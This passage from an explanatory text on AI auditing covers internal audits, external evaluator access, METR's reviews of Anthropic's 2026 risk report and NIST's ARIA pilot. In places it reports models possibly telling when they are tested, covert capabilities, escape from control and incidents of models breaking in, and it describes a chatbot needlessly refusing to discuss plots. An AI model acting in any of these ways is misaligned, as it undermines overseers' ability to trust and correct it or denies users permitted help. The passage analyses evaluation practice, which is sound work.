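In the last stage, **reflection**, the auditors compare the results with the principles they started from and agree with the engineers on repairs. The photo company might retrain its model on more varied faces and make the automatic camera optional. The consultancy might delay the screening tool or abandon it. All the documents go into a design history file, a practice borrowed from the medical device industry, so that people can later see why the company made each decision.

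The audit comes before the launch, so it can still prevent harm. The file also gives outside auditors something to check. But both clients are invented, so the paper doesn't show that the procedure works in practice. Internal auditors also share an interest with the company they examine, as Raji and colleagues admit. Eight of the nine worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, which has Google as a partner.

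### What an auditor can see

External auditors are more independent, but they usually see less. The claims that they can support depend on what the company lets them examine:

| What the auditor can examine | A claim this could support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product or API | This version gave a dangerous answer in 6 of 500 scripted emergencies | Why it did so, and what the next version will do |
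| The developer's written safety case, including unpublished parts | The conclusion follows from the evidence described | Whether the description is accurate and complete |
| The model's internals, training data and earlier versions | The model saw the test questions during training | Whether staff follow the company's safety rules |
| Internal records and staff | The company investigated all 69 sampled complaints within a week | How the model behaves in situations that nobody recorded |

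Paired testing needs only the public product, while replaying an incident, as AISI did with Mythos 5, requires both the model and its logs. An auditor may have the access described in one row but not another. For example, an auditor could have a desk in the company's office and still be unable to run the model without its safeguards.

Accountants went through something similar when companies computerised their accounts in the 1950s. Raji and colleagues recount that auditors kept checking by hand, auditing "around the computer". Companies built thorough controls into the systems only after a fraud scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, and auditors then had to examine those controls directly.

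Access doesn't guarantee a useful audit, however. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators in. Evaluators with access still have to choose a claim to test, decide what would count against it and draw a sample that the company did not pick. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. An auditor who had received only the first batch would have undercounted the incidents.

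### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

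Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic expects its evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and to own no shares in the company.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

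The objection about authority is more serious. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but Anthropic invited METR and could stop inviting it. The social ties are harder to judge, because few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do know each other. Stricter rules about such ties would make evaluators more independent but might also make them less expert.

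Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI. In Cotra's view, companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and readers could tell tough evaluators from friendly ones. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast development, could also help set the standards.

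### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models shows how difficult such claims are to audit. The 186-page report concludes, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

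Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four arguments support the second of these, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. By the report's own account, none of the four supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

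Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. For example, if models can tell when they are being tested, both the tests of current models and the good record of earlier ones become less reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limits on capability disappear as models improve, so their main reason may not hold for the next model.

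They agreed with the report's conclusion but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reviewers read a version of the report that included material Anthropic withheld from the public. Some examples in that version made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the published report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of knowing it.

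Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do the review before METR received wider access and relied entirely on the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not check it against the company's records.

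METR had much more information in November, when it reviewed the same report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is much better than silent deletion. Still, outsiders have to take more on trust from this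 assessment than from the lightweight one in October, which Anthropic left uncut. Cotra's ideal of open evidence conflicts here with Amodei's ideal of deep access, and it isn't obvious how to have both.

Part of an auditor's job is to get companies to correct their arguments, and METR's reviews do seem to have a modest effect of this kind. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

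### How good the audits are

Davis and colleagues reviewed one branch of AI auditing, which examines how an AI model works together with other software, its users and its surroundings. From 4,259 documents they kept 58, and 65.5% of these proposed a way of auditing without applying an existing one. Of the 58 documents, 69% assessed technical performance and only 17.2% assessed usefulness, so an auditor who followed most of this literature could certify the health chatbot's accuracy without checking whether it helped its users.

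The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it missed the recent arrangements between evaluators and AI companies. It also covers only published documents. Many audits are private, and a company that pays for one may prefer not to publish a bad result.

Audits can also go wrong in ways that don't show in the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which they had run on two small models. They altered the test questions and watched how the scores changed. A good benchmark should generally react when the meaning of a question changes and stay steady when only the wording or layout does. They summarised this in a ratio:

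ratio = change in score when the meaning changes / largest change when only wording or layout changes

To avoid dividing by zero, they set a minimum of 0.01 for the denominator. Suppose the score moves by 0.10 when the meaning changes and by 0.08 when the layout changes. The ratio is 1.25, which is barely reassuring. If a bug keeps the wording and layout changes from reaching the model, the software will record no movement from them, divide by 0.01, and report a misleadingly high ratio of 10.

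Li and colleagues really did make this kind of mistake, along with four others:

| What went wrong | How it happened |
|---|---|
| The altered question never reached the test | One program changed the answer labels, but the program that did the scoring built its own prompts and ignored the change |
| The software misread the answers | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers on a benchmark and counted the rest as wrong |
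| The scoring did not follow the benchmark's method | After a repair, the software looked only at the model's likeliest next words, so some scores could not change at all |
| The margins of error were wrong | The calculation treated original and altered questions as unrelated, which made the margins too wide |
| The ratio did not suit the benchmark | On the social-bias test BBQ, a fair model should hardly react to a change of group, but the ratio treats that as a weakness |

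The team introduced the scoring fault while fixing an earlier one, and noticed it only by inspecting the raw output. A regulator who received only the final numbers could not have found it. Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The study shows that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are.

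### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to make audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote need an independent audit for bias within the previous year. They have to publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

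impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30% of black applicants and 40% of white applicants, and no group has a higher selection rate than white applicants, the ratio for black applicants is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the software.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report may use no such software, or may have decided that a manager's final say puts its software outside the law, and outsiders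 can't tell which.

Enforcement has also been weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Are audits theatre?

Critics say that many AI audits are for show, and that companies display a certificate without changing what they do. The New York law supports their criticism, as does the audit that HireVue commissioned, from which it excluded its most controversial features. Raji and colleagues warned in 2020 that audits could become "acts of reputation management". A useless audit may also do harm, because a health service that has seen a certificate might skip its own tests.

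Defenders of auditing reply that these faults come from how audits are designed, and that clear standards, proper access and real penalties would fix them. Evidence from other industries gives this some support. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one accident per two million commercial flights, and surveys in which companies respected tax audits more when the auditors followed a fixed and tested method. However, aviation's safety record is also due in large part to other factors, including better engines and a long history of investigating crashes.

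Each remedy also has a limit. A standard helps most when people already know what to measure. The health service could write one now for how quickly a company must answer complaints, but Cotra argues that the science isn't ready for a standard for ruling out hidden misalignment. Access helps only if auditors may report what they find, and Anthropic's redactions show how much a company can withhold for reasons that may be legitimate. New York already had fines, but they don't deter employers who can decide that the law doesn't apply to them and are unlikely to be inspected carefully.

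How strict an audit is may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them with fees collected from developers. The auditors would still need expertise that is now scarce, but they could publish unwelcome findings without losing the client.

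## Combining tests, human judgments and field use: the NIST pilot

Auditors, red teams and ordinary users can reach different conclusions about the same system, so someone has to decide how to combine their results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to do this in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST tested AI applications with fixed prompts, red teaming and field tests, collected people's judgments of the conversations, and combined those judgments into a risk score. The pilot was too small to reveal much about the applications, but NIST published enough numbers for outsiders to see how the formula for a combined score determines which evidence affects it.

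### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. These were chatbots for three harmless tasks, each of which the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) matched to a serious risk. The TV Spoilers chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user has reached, which stands in for keeping dangerous information, such as facts about biological materials, from people who might misuse it. The Meal Planner chatbot has to respect allergies and diets, which stands in for serving different groups of people equally well. Pathfinder is a travel planner, and its invented landmarks or impossible routes stand in for confident falsehoods of any kind.

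Spoilers are harmless, so NIST could let volunteers attack the chatbots freely. But a developer may have trained its model extensively to refuse questions about pathogens and not at all to withhold spoilers. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) leaves it to each round of ARIA to establish how well the tasks represent the real risks.

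NIST (2025) lists only 16 fixed prompts: three about the series *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore and eight about a Fourth of July cookout, one of which asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the much larger red teaming exercise, which was open to any adult living in the United States. In September and October 2024, participants tried to make three models break their rules, for example by getting a travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

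Field testers chose their own TV series, meal or trip and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. This is closer to ordinary use, although nobody checked which meals the testers later cooked.

### How people judged the conversations

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. Four of them judged whether the chatbot had violated its guardrail, the rule for its task. A chatbot could violate it by revealing forbidden information or withholding information it should have given. Two annotators judged each of the other qualities, such as how useful the conversation was.

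In the design by Schwartz and colleagues, annotators judge only what is in the dialogue and do not guess at the user's motives. Nobody tells them whether the user was a red teamer or an ordinary user, though an obvious attack would reveal it. If they find a violation, they label the dialogue in every other category; otherwise they judge only its usefulness. The pilot's totals fit this plan, with 391 labels for usefulness and between 62 and 100 for each of the other three categories. A score for superfluous content, for example, therefore probably describes dialogues in which annotators had already found a violation.

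Field testers also filled in a questionnaire. They rated the information on seven-point scales, such as "unhelpful" to "helpful", and reported whether the chatbot had broken the rule for the task. They also answered questions about trust and how likely they were to watch the series, prepare the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and what strategy they had used.

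### The guardrail labels before and after calibration

NIST published the guardrail labels from before and after calibration, a process meant to make annotators apply the same standard:

| Did the chatbot violate its guardrail? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | none listed |
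| Total | 964 | 267 |

The design document describes calibration as regular discussion of difficult cases, followed by a formal review in which annotators settle their differences by consensus. If they can't agree, NIST keeps the conflicting answers instead of taking a majority vote.

Among the clear answers, violations fell from 29% to 18% after calibration. The two columns do not cover the same cases, so this drop does not show that a third of the violations were false alarms. The first column contains almost two labels per dialogue. It is unclear whether the 267 cases in the second are labels or dialogues. Even if each were a separate dialogue, they would cover only about half of the 508, and the missing dialogues could have contained many violations or very few. A fair comparison would require labels from before and after calibration for the same dialogues.

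The 111 undecided labels may be informative too. If an annotator can't tell whether a chatbot broke its rule, the rule may be unclear, and NIST could clarify it before the next round.

### From single answers to one score

NIST's score, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), runs from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. It is calculated as a tree, with answers to single questions at the bottom and the overall score at the top. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the overall score is the maximum of the three test scores. The levels below use averages, except for some field-testing results, which use medians. The published numbers fit a median only for the field testers' own answers.

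For the meal planner, the calculation runs as follows:

- **Fixed prompts:** the annotators' scores on five questions were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30.
- **Red teaming:** the annotators' average was 3.74 and the red teamers' was 3.05, which gives 3.39.
- **Field testing:** the annotators' average was 3.56 and the users' median was 2.03, which gives 2.80.
- **Overall:** max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30.

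NIST published such trees for three applications. The last row of the table below shows what the result would have been if the top of each tree had used an average instead. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
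| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Published score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

The meal planner's published score depends entirely on eight scripted prompts about a cookout. Its field-testing score could have been anywhere from 0 to 6.30 without changing the published score. The travel planner's published score depends only on red teaming, and the TV chatbot's depends only on field testing.

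Schwartz and colleagues used a maximum because an average can let strengths in one area hide weaknesses in another. If a health chatbot gave dangerous advice to red teamers but pleased everyone else, the health service would want to know about the danger.

But taking the highest score also favors scores that are too high by chance. Suppose an application is equally risky in all three tests and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the three will then be about 0.85 points too high on average. The smallest test usually has the largest error, so it's more likely than the others to set the overall score by chance. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples and carried through to its overall score. The users' opinions in all three trees came from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Because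 the trees don't include a measure of uncertainty, Greenberg and colleagues consider them better for describing applications than for ranking them.

The choice between a mean and a median also matters. Field testers gave the TV chatbot scores of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.0 for revealing spoilers. The median is 5.00, so the answer about spoilers had no influence on the score, even though spoilers were the risk the task was meant to test. Using the mean, 3.33, would have made the field-testing score 3.46 and lowered the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55, which is the red-teaming score.

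NIST also waited until after the testing to match the questions to the quality it was scoring. That is reasonable in a pilot, but preregistration would protect better against convenient choices. NIST plans to match them earlier in future.

### When users and annotators disagree

In the field tests, users were more positive than annotators about two of the chatbots and more negative about the third:

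| | Users, overall | Annotators, overall | Users, rule broken | Annotators, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 1.67 | 3.06 | 3.33 | 3.42 |
| TV Spoilers | 5.00 | 3.58 | 0.0 | 3.26 |
| Meal Planner | 2.03 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 2.50 |

The overall scores combine different questions, so a gap between them is not necessarily a disagreement. The scores on whether the chatbot broke its rule should be easier to compare. For TV Spoilers, a score of 0.0 means at least half of the users strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed any spoilers, yet the annotators recorded a fair number of violations.

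The users may have missed the spoilers, because someone who hasn't seen the end of a series can't always recognise that a chatbot has revealed it, whereas the annotators had reference material about the plots. But the annotators also counted a violation when the chatbot withheld harmless information, while the users were asked only about spoilers. A chatbot that refused to discuss plots at all would therefore produce this pattern, and users would find it unhelpful, as they did here. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* gives an example of such a reply, in which a chatbot declines to provide plot details from any film or show and offers to talk about themes.

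Averaging the two scores cannot show which explanation is right. The annotation design distinguishes revealing from withholding, so NIST could count each separately and then read the dialogues on which users and annotators differed.

The gap between the meal planner's results on fixed prompts and in field testing needs similar work. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. But annotators, who used the same five questions for both tests, also found far fewer faults in the field test. Their average score was 2.84 for the field-test dialogues, compared with 6.30 for the fixed prompts. Faults that users missed therefore can't explain most of the gap.

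To separate the other two explanations, researchers could send the field testers' opening messages to the meal planner as a script. If it failed on those too, the automated format would be the likely cause. If it did well, the likely cause would be the cookout prompts.

When a decision can't wait for such checks, it makes sense to give more weight to the test most relevant to the decision, and to let a single bad result delay a launch if the possible harm is severe. A health service could accept a chatbot that users find slightly wordy, but it should investigate even one credible case of a missed stroke, whatever the average score.

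### Before, afterwards or alongside

Evaluators can use qualitative work to decide what to measure. Schwartz and colleagues, in the paper on first- and second-order effects, recommend starting with the people a system will affect and agreeing with them on the problem and the goal. These people's input then guides red teaming and field testing. Field testing shows to what extent failures occur in regular use. For the health chatbot, nurses might mention that older patients play down their pain. Evaluators could then write test conversations in which a patient with crushing chest pain says "it's nothing really."

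Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, proposes a more formal version. Evaluators draw up structured maps of the subject and the evaluation process, then use human judgment at specific points where a machine can't replace it. This makes gaps in a test easier to find, but neither a map nor a list compiled from interviews will include a problem that nobody thought of.

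Qualitative work can also come afterwards, to explain a result. The researchers in the British medical trial read transcripts to learn why people with chatbots had done no better. Because they already knew the result, they could easily have found a story that fit it without being right. A good explanation should lead to a prediction that somebody can test on new data, as the UK AI Security Institute did by replaying its incident with extra information.

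In ARIA's field test, users and annotators judged the same conversations. Their judgments can serve as a check on each other if neither group sees the other's answers and both answer the same question. In the design document, the questionnaires are separate from the annotation, so the groups probably didn't see each other's answers. But they answered different questions about spoilers. NIST plans to align the annotators' questions with those in the questionnaires before the next round.

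A project can use all three arrangements. The health service might interview nurses, run a trial in which patients and doctors both judge the advice, and then read the conversations on which patients and doctors disagreed. Doing all three would cost more than any one method, so it makes most sense when the decision affects many patients.

### What a score leaves out

ARIA's score used only five of the field testers' answers. It left out their written reasons, whether they trusted the chatbot, and whether they intended to act on its advice, although intention was the closest the pilot came to measuring a second-order effect. The score also used the red teamers' number of successful attacks and their rating of how relevant the chatbot's answers were, but not their descriptions of how they had attacked. A developer trying to fix the chatbot would probably learn more from those descriptions than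 from the score.

Different faults can also produce the same score. A TV chatbot that reveals every ending and one that refuses to discuss any plot both violate the guardrail, but they need opposite fixes. Other scores may depend little on the application. In field testing, annotators gave three chatbots with different tasks scores of 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous content. Scores this similar probably reflect the question, or how NIST processed the answers, more than the chatbots.

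NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* states that the score is the whole tree, not just the number at the top, and that a summary at any point in the tree could be text. This is sensible, because a reader who sees 6.30 can trace it down the tree to the fixed prompts. But even the lowest levels of the published trees are numbers. NIST could attach a few dialogues to each high score.

Many readers will still remember only the top number. NIST (2024) stated that ARIA is a research effort and "not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes". Advertising the 2.88 as proof of safety or quoting the 6.30 as proof of danger would misuse the pilot.

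### A manual and a larger proposal

On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Anyone planning one should choose the scoring formula before seeing the results, because the choice between a maximum and an average changed the meal planner's score by more than two points.

The FRAME programme comes from two of ARIA's designers, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters. In their proposal of March 2026, Schwartz and Waters divide evidence into three layers:

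| Layer | Typical sources | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Benchmarks and automated attacks | Can the model solve a standard set of algebra problems? |
| Contextual | User research, audits, local pilots and incident reports | What workarounds did staff use during this pilot? |
| Systematic | Long studies and monitoring at many sites | Does the tool save staff time or create rework? |

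They compare the first layer to laboratory results, the second to a doctor's case reports and the third to tracking a disease across a population. In their view, most AI evidence belongs to the first two layers, which rarely connect. A manager may know a model's benchmark score and have read about one company's experience, but still not know what will happen in another workplace.

FRAME would collect evidence in a "testing sandbox", where large panels would use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks. The panellists would describe how they used a tool, adapted it or gave up on it, instead of just labelling its answers. A "metrics hub" would then turn these accounts into regular indicators of how useful a system is, how much friction it causes and how well it works under varied use.

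The hub will face the same problem as ARIA's score. Schwartz and Waters rightly complain that readers can't tell from an "11% hallucination rate" what the 11% is a share of, for whom or under which conditions, and a friction score of 4 could be just as unclear. They would need to publish the accounts behind each indicator, or at least a random selection. Outside sponsors are to support the trials, so it also matters whether FRAME can publish results that sponsors dislike.

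Remote panels also can't show whether a tool changes colleagues' jobs or leads people to write prompts during their lunch breaks, because each panellist works alone on a set task for an hour. The Berkeley researchers saw much of the extra work begin in these ways. The sandbox could show how differently people use the same tool, but FRAME would also need long studies inside workplaces to produce the third layer of evidence.
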